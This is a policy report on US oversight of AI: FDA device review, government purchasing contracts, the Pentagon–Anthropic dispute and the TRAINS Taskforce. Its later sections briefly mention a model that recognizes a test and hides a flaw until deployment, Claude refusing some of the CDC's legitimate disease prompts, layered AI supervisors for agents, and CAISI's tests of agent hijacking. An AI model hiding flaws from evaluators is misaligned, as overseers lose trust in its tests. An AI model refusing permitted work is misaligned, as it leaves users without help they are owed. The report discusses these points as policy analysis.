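The FDA's review of UpDoc, a phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is an example of how a review works. The steps below come from the agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* and the clearance letter, FDA (2025).

1. **Intended use.** The company stated that the app gives patients insulin instructions based on a plan set by their own healthcare provider. It is available only by prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it.
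2. **Risk class and route.** The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. UpDoc is in the middle class, like most AI devices, and used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. UpDoc compared itself with d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator.
3. **Evidence.** The company supplied software tests, a risk analysis, and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. It supplied no clinical study.
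4. **Decision.** The FDA received the application on September 29, 2025 and cleared the app on December 23, 85 days later.
5. **Later changes.** The FDA also approved a plan listing six kinds of change that the company may make without a new application.
6. **After sale.** The company must report harmful events, document changes to the design, and apply again if a change outside the plan could significantly affect safety.

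Other devices need more evidence. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the "de novo" route, and a high-risk device needs premarket approval, for which the company must produce clinical evidence.

The FDA took 85 days to review an insulin calculator with a close predecessor, while the government's voluntary review of a covered frontier model lasts up to 30 days. The FDA can take longer because the company cannot sell its product until the agency decides.

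UpDoc's maker describes it as the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Weekly Inference*. The language model handles the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, argues that the main risk is therefore that the model will pass on wrong facts, such as a misheard blood sugar reading, rather than invent a dose.

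The FDA's public documents never mention a language model. They describe a "Conversation Service" without identifying the model behind it, its version or its settings. This may explain why The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that no authorized device used a large language model as of September 2026. According to the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the agency has encouraged companies to provide this information in their public summaries so that it can mark such devices on the list.

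A branch chief in the Division of Chemistry and Toxicology Devices signed UpDoc's clearance, under a regulation written for calculators that predict lung function. The FDA assigns reviewers by medical purpose, so the staff who cleared the app were specialists in products like insulin calculators. The agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence coordinates work on AI but takes no part in authorization decisions, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. A frontier AI evaluator would find few FDA teams organized around the technology, and the agency dismissed some of its AI device reviewers in the 2025 layoffs.

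### Agreeing on changes in advance

Device law is designed for products that change little after sale, but AI developers expect to update their models. To address this, the FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress authorized them in 2022. In such a plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect safety, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another application.

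Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans, has used such a plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared the authorized version with an update that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. They tested both on data from the same 300 patients, which the developers had kept out of training.

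| | Authorized version | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it, correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The plan required evidence only that the update was no more than 10 percentage points worse. For patients with the disease, the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the update passed. The margin is generous, since a loss of 10 points would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve, although the preset margin and sealed test set limited their ability to skew the results in its favor.

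Frontier developers also update models between major releases, and CAISI has too few staff to repeat every test after each update. A similar plan could list routine updates and the tests each must pass. Its margin would have to work the other way, because the evaluator wants evidence that a dangerous ability has not grown by more than a set amount. The EU AI Act already applies the idea beyond medicine. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes the law's exception for changes that a provider defined at its first assessment.

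*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses European device rules, notes that such plans cover only changes the company can foresee when it applies. UpDoc's plan forbids changes to the core dosing logic, but a new frontier model can differ from its predecessor in ways that even its developer did not expect. These plans therefore suit small updates to a model the government has already tested, but would be of little use for the next major release.

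### How good the evidence is

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after an update on September 4, 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA says the list is not comprehensive.

Few of these products have public evidence that they help patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every device authorized through December 5, 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

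The title overstates the finding a little. The study identified trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so it could have missed a trial that a company left out. The FDA also sees evidence that it does not publish. Still, the result suggests that the power to demand evidence does not guarantee strong evidence, because under the 510(k) route the FDA judges whether a product resembles an older one, not whether patients do better.

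Weak clinical evidence may also predict problems after a device is sold. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices authorized through August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
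| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one, but much of that gap may come from other differences between the products. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. After adjusting for such features, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so these estimates are only weak evidence that better testing prevents recalls.

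The finding about causes is more useful to frontier evaluators. The most commonly reported problems among recalled devices involved how people used them, including in ways the manufacturer had not expected. Reviewers had a written statement of each device's intended use and still could not anticipate all of these problems. A frontier model has no such statement, and its users are far more varied.

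### Products built on general-purpose models

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI in November 2024 and again in November 2025, the second time on mental health devices. The chair, Ami Bhatt, opened the second meeting by saying it would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). That kept the discussion within the agency's remit but left out the products most people were using. Steptoe notes that "therapy/companionship" ranked first among uses of generative AI in a 2025 Harvard Business Review list, while the FDA had not authorized any AI device for mental health.

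On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the approach in the paper would rate risk on two scales: how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that offers general information would face lighter review than software that changes a patient's treatment by itself.

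*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares testing such a device to training a doctor. The company would first run the device on standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behavior, then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. Options include conversations with standardized patients (people trained to present the same case each time) and "shadow deployment", in which the device handles real cases but its answers do not affect care.

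These methods could help fill a gap in frontier oversight, since the NSA is poorly suited to studying harm to consumers. Tests with standardized patients could show how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager, whether or not the chatbot is legally a device. The FDA's clinical and statistical reviewers would be well qualified to design these tests, though they would have no power over the developer.

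Under the paper, the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished product, even when another company built the model inside it. The FDA does not propose to review the underlying models itself. It asked how manufacturers could detect changes a developer makes to its model, which is difficult for a small company that rents access to a frontier model.

It also suggested "foundation model device master files". A model developer could send the FDA confidential information about its model, and device companies could cite the file with the developer's permission. These files would be the FDA's most direct source of information about frontier models, and CAISI could learn from them if the developer agreed to share them. But submitting them would be voluntary, and developers could choose what to include.

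The paper is not guidance, and the FDA has declined to say whether the paper's ideas fit within the agency's existing legal powers. The agency's earlier work on AI suggests that rules could take years. It published a discussion paper in 2019 and the main guidance documents several years later. Meanwhile, Innolitics reports that a pilot called TEMPO lets at least one generative AI product, Limbic's Unpacked, stay on the market while the company gathers evidence for an application.

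### Detecting models that get worse

The discussion paper asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

Monitoring of medical AI is still rudimentary. According to ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI*, no clinical AI model is regularly tested during use to check that it remains accurate. A model can get worse when a hospital buys a new scanner, treats different patients or changes its computer systems, and the usual safeguard is a doctor who notices something odd. The PRECISE-AI program at ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, is funding tools to detect such a decline, find its cause and correct it without human supervision. An independent group checks the tools. The health department wants the results in an open-source repository, according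 to Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools*, so other agencies could use them.

Declines in a device's accuracy are hard to detect. In a hypothetical example, a device normally catches 90% of strokes and a hospital sees 50 strokes a month, so the device should miss about five. If the hospital investigates whenever the device misses ten or more in a month, it will raise a false alarm in about one month in 40. If the device's accuracy falls to 80%, the hospital will notice in the first month only a little more than half the time.

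The hospital finds out who had a stroke, but a frontier developer rarely learns whether a user who asked about a toxin intended to harm someone, so it cannot calculate how often its safeguards fail. PRECISE-AI's statistical tools may therefore transfer well to models that agencies use for routine work with checkable answers, but poorly to monitoring for rare misuse.

A second ARPA-H program, ADVOCATE, comes closer to the problem of overseeing frontier AI. ARPA-H announced up to $62.7 million over four years for the program, which funds AI agents that support heart failure patients between appointments. That averages slightly more per year than CAISI's whole 2026 budget. Three teams, including UpDoc, are building the agents and must apply for FDA authorization within two years. Stanford University is building a separate AI supervisor to monitor the agents. It first filters out unusual cases,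 then applies fixed rules, and finally sends the hardest cases to a more expensive agent that audits individual claims and gives its reasons. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the program independently.

Developers of general-purpose agents need the same kind of layered supervision, since people cannot read everything an agent does. The Stanford supervisor is meant to work for any disease, and the program's manager told reporters he would like it to be open source, although ARPA-H has not required this (Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*). The supervisor's main advantage is that it can compare each action of a heart failure agent with approved treatment protocols. This may be hard to copy, because nobody has written a protocol for everything a frontier model might do.

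Even the FDA may lack some of the powers it needs to monitor medical AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new authority to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment. A licensing law for frontier models would have to settle from the start what authority the regulator has after deployment.

### Copying the FDA for frontier models

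The FDA has been a popular model among people who want the government to license frontier AI, as some bills in Congress would require. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deploy AI widely. *Safe Before Sale*, published that year by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, makes a longer case for an FDA-style approach. It argues that developers should have to prove safety and that a regulator should examine the evidence directly. Both requirements would correct weaknesses in CAISI's voluntary arrangements.

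Daniel Carpenter, whose history of bureaucratic autonomy helps explain how agencies gain influence, is also a leading scholar of the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell warned that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier models badly. They argued that the product is hard to define, the range of possible harms is unknown, those harms can spread, and many companies shape a system between training and use.

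The FDA's recent experience supports most of these objections. The agency defines a product by its intended use, and for general-purpose models it chose to judge the finished device rather than the model. Evaluators cannot count the attacks a model might enable the way Fibresolve's reviewers could count missed diagnoses. A faulty scanner mainly harms the patients it scans, while a model that helps an attacker harms people who never used it. These are strong arguments against asking the FDA to approve frontier models, but weaker ones against requiring developers to submit evidence to a specialist body before release.

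Supporters and critics also need to say which part of the FDA they mean. New drugs must go through large clinical trials before approval, whereas most AI devices only have to resemble a product already on sale. The device standard would be a poor choice for frontier models because small differences add up. If each new model were 5% better at a dangerous task than the last, each would closely resemble its predecessor, but the tenth would be 63% better than the original.

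## Buying power: what contracts can require of AI developers

Agencies without the FDA's power to block a sale can still get some of the same evidence by requiring it in their purchase contracts. If a developer promises test results in a contract and fails to deliver them, the agency can withhold payment or cancel the contract.

### How a purchase creates obligations

A federal agency can ask a developer for its test results, access to run its own tests, incident reports, and the right to use the model in particular ways. If the developer refuses, the agency can buy from someone else. This requires no new law because both sides sign the contract voluntarily.

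A contract is also narrower than a law because it binds only companies that want the business and covers only the product they sell. Anthropic, for example, makes a separate version of Claude for national security users, called Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes block it. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Testing Claude Gov could therefore reveal what the underlying model can do, but little about the safeguards in the commercial version.

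The same ruling describes the best-documented testing to come out of a purchase. Before approving each new Claude model for operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test its security and evaluate its answers to prompts that imitate real tasks, comparing them with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise the evaluation. The Pentagon got this arrangement without legislation, but the tests take place before the military uses a model, which may be long after the public release. They measure how well the model does military work, not how dangerous it is.

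### Federal spending compared with a developer's revenue

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 through March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, and the total could reach $91.8 billion if they ordered everything the contracts allow.

The $7.2 billion in federal AI contracts over two and a half years averages about $2.9 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $30 billion in early April 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat*. Even if Anthropic had received all the contract money, it would have made up only about a tenth of the company's revenue at the April rate. In practice, large contractors hold most of the contract value. The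 $7.2 billion is also a rough figure, because it leaves out AI that agencies buy within broader software deals and includes many contracts unrelated to frontier models.

The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value. The Department of Health and Human Services is second, with $138 million, which is less than two days of Anthropic's revenue. A civilian agency's threat to stop buying would therefore put little of a leading developer's income at risk.

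A federal ban can hurt a developer far more than losing a contract, because many of its private customers also work for the government. Anthropic told the court that a ban reaching defense contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and the government did not rebut this. That loss would be at least 20 times the $100 million a year that Anthropic could have earned from its Pentagon contract.

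### What the purchasing rules ask of sellers

Most of the government-wide contracting tools come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for them.

| Instrument | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| OMB memorandum on AI use, April 2025 | Agencies must test "high-impact" AI, which can affect people's rights or safety, before using it |
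| OMB memorandum on AI purchasing, April 2025 | Sellers must let agencies monitor performance, give notice before adding new AI features, and get consent before training commercial models on nonpublic government data |
| GSA low-price agreements, August and September 2025 | Developers offer their products to agencies at nominal prices |
| OMB guidance on model neutrality, December 2025 | Sellers of language models must provide their acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs |
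| GSA's proposed AI clause, March 2026 | Sellers would license their systems for any lawful government purpose and report security incidents |
| CAISI's agreement with GSA, March 2026 | CAISI helps GSA and other agencies evaluate models, with no duty on sellers |

None of these instruments requires a seller to show how much its model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. The April 2025 memoranda also exempt national security systems, so they do not cover the military's classified work.

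The neutrality rules come closest to a government-wide condition on how a model behaves. They carry out a July 2025 executive order that requires the language models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency cancels a contract because the seller broke these terms, the seller must pay the cost of removing the model. But the order also directed OMB to avoid requiring model weights and other sensitive technical data where practicable, and developers already publish most of the documents on the minimum list. The rules therefore give evaluators little new information. However, they show that the White House can attach a condition to every purchase of a language model within a few months, and it could do the same for safety testing.

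The low-price agreements gave agencies very little to bargain with. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 per agency, Google 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. If each of the 441 federal agencies that Denford and colleagues count had paid $1, the seller would have received $441. Agencies had almost no current payments to withhold, though they could still threaten not to buy later, since the developers were presumably investing in future sales.

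When CAISI signed its agreement, FedScoop noted that the administration was also tightening its control over what models output and how the government may use them. It was using its buying power to get different answers from the models and fewer restrictions on their use. Neither effort required sellers to accept a safety test.

### CAISI's agreement with GSA

GSA runs USAi, a platform on which agencies can try several companies' models before buying. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of 2026 (Bordoloi, 2026). NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (March 18, 2026) describes an agreement under which CAISI will help write guidelines for testing models before agencies deploy them and will supply tools to measure how the models perform afterwards. GSA says CAISI will also help it choose and interpret benchmarks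 and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows.

Here expertise carries over in the opposite direction, as CAISI, despite its small staff, is lending its expertise to agencies that want AI for office work. CAISI may also learn from this work, since staff who watch a model handle thousands of ordinary tasks see where it fails, although this doesn't show them how well it can hack.

No public evidence shows that an evaluation has changed a federal purchase of a frontier model. NIST has announced no results from USAi testing, but that is only weak evidence that none exist, because the administration restricted CAISI's publications in June.

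The best-known removal of a model from USAi was a response to a social media post by Trump and was unrelated to testing. On February 27, 2026, GSA told agencies that USAi would immediately suspend all Anthropic models. CAISI signed its agreement with GSA 19 days later.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

#### The contracts and the two forbidden uses

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's ran for two years. Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

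Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI chatbots. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

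Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law that can force companies to supply the government. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

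#### The designation

On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

Civilian agencies complied within days, including the Treasury, the Office of Personnel Management and the State Department, which cut off Claude. The Energy Department's NNSA, which had tested Claude for nuclear risks, told teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear from the court's ruling whether those orders affected the safety tests.

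Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3 under two laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and a 2010 law that lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of a "supply chain risk". The 2010 law defines this as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system.

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, one for each law. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) sets out its case against the designation under the 2018 act, a challenge that belongs in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

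| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | 2010 supply-chain law | 2018 supply-chain act |
| First ruling | Blocked the government's actions, March 2026 | Declined to pause the designation, April 8, 2026 |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1, September 25, 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a chance to respond before the penalty. The entire rationale for the designation was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, dated after Hegseth had announced his decision. The day after the formal determination, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that the stated security reason was a pretext. She also held that the 2010 law gave Hegseth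 no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon much more latitude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block uses the department considered authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

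On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, but other agencies may buy it.

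#### Each side's case

The Pentagon argues that a military cannot depend on a supplier that decides which lawful missions its product may support. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Joel Thayer makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objects that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty that such a supplier creates for commanders.

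Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic said it had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The two sides also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to a model already in military use. In a March 17 declaration, Michael warned that the company might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't change a deployed model, switch it off or see the military's prompts. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the shut-off claim and discussed only the risk that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

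That second argument is technically stronger. Each new Claude model replaces the old one, and a model that recognizes a test might hide a flaw until after deployment. But the same is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon also never explained in the record why its own testing of each new version would miss such sabotage. The remaining difference was whether officials trusted the company, and the two courts disagreed about how much evidence that judgment needed.

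#### The NSA's exception

The NSA, part of the Defense Department, kept using Anthropic's models. In April, Axios reported that the agency was using Mythos Preview, the company's most powerful model at the time. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles personally approved the arrangement because of a chip shortage on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which cites The New York Times.

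The government was therefore defending the designation in court while looking for ways to adopt the company's best model, as Axios reported in May in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was still "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic after remarks by Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department houses CAISI.

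### Where the pressure worked

The Pentagon had considerable leverage over terms of use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. But Anthropic kept its last two restrictions despite the threat of losing billions of dollars in revenue.

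How much pressure an agency can put on a developer depends largely on whether it can do without the product, and most of the Pentagon could. Michael said in September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that work on the Maven Smart System had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Maven's developer, Palantir, said in October that the company had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men have reasons to play down the disruption, but the speed of the change suggests that the models were fairly easy to swap for this work.

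The NSA couldn't easily do without Mythos, so it used the model despite its parent department's ban. This is a poor sign for using contracts to oversee frontier models, because the agencies best able to judge a dangerous model are often the ones that most want to use it. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. An agency with several suppliers can refuse one that won't accept a test.

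In June, when the administration wanted to hold back Anthropic's newest models, it used export controls instead of purchasing.

### Whether any of this served safety testing

The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses. Neither side made testing a condition of the deal. The dispute produced no new test results, no incident reports and no access for CAISI.

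Tests could have checked Anthropic's claim about autonomous weapons. The contract could have allowed Claude's use in these weapons only after the Pentagon's operational test office had shown that a system using it met a stated error rate. This term would have left the decision with the military and given both sides evidence to argue about. But the office was short of staff after the 2025 cuts, and Anthropic might still have refused because it also objected on principle. Tests could not have settled the dispute over surveillance, which was mainly about what the law should allow.

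The government does not seem to have lost access to Anthropic's models for testing because of the dispute. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, then gave government partners access. It also renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI, which announced the new terms in May while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court. The company had strong reasons to cooperate, including its hope of winning back government business, so other developers might react differently.

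Over the longer term, developers may become less candid. A company that tells the government its model is unreliable for some purpose gives evaluators useful information, but it has a reason to keep quiet if it expects officials to treat the warning as disloyalty. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. No public evidence yet shows a developer withholding a safety finding for this reason, and such evidence would be hard to obtain.

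### Pooling purchases under common tests

Agencies could combine their buying power by agreeing on one set of tests that any frontier developer must accept before selling to any agency. The neutrality rules provide a template for a government-wide condition. A safety clause could require the developer to give CAISI early access to its models with reduced safeguards, send it the results of the developer's own tests and report serious incidents within a fixed time. The five leading American developers already give CAISI access voluntarily, so the clause would require little more of them at first, but they would risk losing federal sales if they withdrew later.

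Pooling would also save work, because one careful evaluation could serve dozens of buyers. GSA says it built USAi so that agencies could test models "without duplicating resources". Pooling could also help pay for the testing through a fee on sales. GSA already charges 0.75% on sales through its main purchasing schedules. The same rate on all $2.9 billion of yearly federal AI commitments would raise about $22 million, almost one and a half times CAISI's 2026 budget. Congress would probably have to act before GSA could collect it, because most of that spending belongs to the Pentagon and does not go through GSA.

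The Pentagon's share is also the main difficulty. The other agencies' contracts have a potential value of about $1.1 billion, too little to worry a company with $30 billion in annual revenue. But including the Pentagon would require the consent of the department that has fought hardest against letting anyone else limit its use of AI. If agencies can get waivers whenever they badly need a model, as the NSA's exception suggests they might, the clause will be weakest for the most powerful models.

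Agencies also need different things from a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look like misuse. Anthropic and its partners adjusted the model's use to suit the agency's work. A common standard for safeguards would have to allow such changes to avoid blocking legitimate work. Testing all models for dangerous capabilities in the same way would raise fewer problems, since a model's abilities are the same whoever buys it.

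Smaller companies might struggle to pay for testing. Denford and colleagues found that 87% of vendors hold only one or two AI contracts. Limiting the clause to developers of frontier models would exempt nearly all of them, but officials would then need a workable definition of a frontier model. The White House's unpublished framework reportedly lacks one.

Central purchasing also makes political exclusion easier. On February 27, GSA removed Claude from USAi for every agency on the platform in a single decision, without a test or a hearing. A pooled rule could guard against this by requiring GSA to publish a reason and evaluate a model before removing it, except in emergencies. Judge Lin's ruling gives sellers some protection against retaliation, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests they have less when the Pentagon cites national security.

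Finally, a developer can turn down government business if it objects to the conditions. Anthropic gave up a contract worth up to $200 million over two prohibited uses, and its revenue kept growing. A developer that objected to a testing clause could do the same, leaving the government with no contract through which to test its models.

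## One central body or many agencies

If agencies agreed on one set of tests for every frontier model they buy, CAISI would be the obvious choice to run the tests, because it already has agreements with the five leading American developers. But CAISI is too small to employ all the weapons scientists, code-breakers and virologists it needs, so it borrows them mainly through the TRAINS Taskforce.

### How the TRAINS Taskforce works

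The Commerce Department announced the taskforce on November 20, 2024, a month after President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. According to NIST, the first members were:

- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

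CAISI chairs the group, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Each agency contributes experts, equipment and other resources, and the members develop new tests together.

Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, together with its public announcements, give the outline of a joint test.

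1. CAISI gets the model through its agreement with the developer. The developer waives its terms of service, which would otherwise forbid testers from trying to break the model's safeguards.
2. Specialists from member agencies join CAISI's staff in testing the model in their fields.
3. CAISI gives the results to the developer in confidence, so that the developer can improve its safeguards.
4. The taskforce passes its findings to national security agencies for use in their own work.

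Other agencies have a stated role in only one of the four kinds of testing on the slides, the national security evaluations of cyber, chemical and biological abilities. The other three measure general skills such as mathematics, evaluate Chinese models, and test whether outsiders can hijack AI agents. For the hijacking tests, CAISI used engineers it already had to build a copy of Google Workspace and have language models fill it with thousands of realistic files.

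Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten Energy Department laboratories in the group that tests frontier models, named two representatives when it joined. They are Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist who leads a group on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Hodas is a clear example of possible carry-over, since he worked on AI for the laboratory's own missions before joining. However, the announcement came before either had done any testing, so it shows who was available but not what they contributed.

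The taskforce's output is hard to establish. NIST does not appear to have credited the taskforce with any published assessment. It credits CAISI with more than 40 evaluations and reports that taskforce evaluators take part in tests, but has not said how many. NNSA's nuclear work with Anthropic, the best-documented use of an agency's expertise on a frontier model, began seven months before the taskforce existed. An agency with knowledge nobody else has can evidently work directly with a developer. A central group matters more for cyber and biological risks, where several agencies each have part of the relevant knowledge.

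### What it costs to divide the work

Anthropic dealt with at least seven federal offices in 2026. It had a testing agreement with CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, a nuclear safety project with NNSA, and a contract dispute with the Pentagon. It was on GSA's purchasing platform until February, and the FTC investigated it. The NSA reportedly asked it to pause its code-breaking research, and another Commerce Department office put export controls on its models. The offices' aims differed. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove restrictions on Claude, while the Commerce Department restricted who could use the company's newest models.

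A central body reduces the number of agreements to negotiate. If ten agencies each signed a testing agreement with each of the five leading developers, they would need 50 agreements. If CAISI signed one with each developer and one with each agency, it would need 15. Separate agencies' agreements could also set different rules on access, redaction and the protection of trade secrets.

Two agencies may also run the same test. CAISI evaluates cyber abilities in unclassified settings, while the NSA helps run the classified benchmark. Some duplication is useful because one team can catch what another misses, but only if they share their results. Suppose two teams each miss a dangerous ability one time in five, for unrelated reasons. An official who sees both results would miss it only one time in 25, instead of one time in five with a single result. The real benefit would be smaller because teams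 often use similar methods and make similar mistakes.

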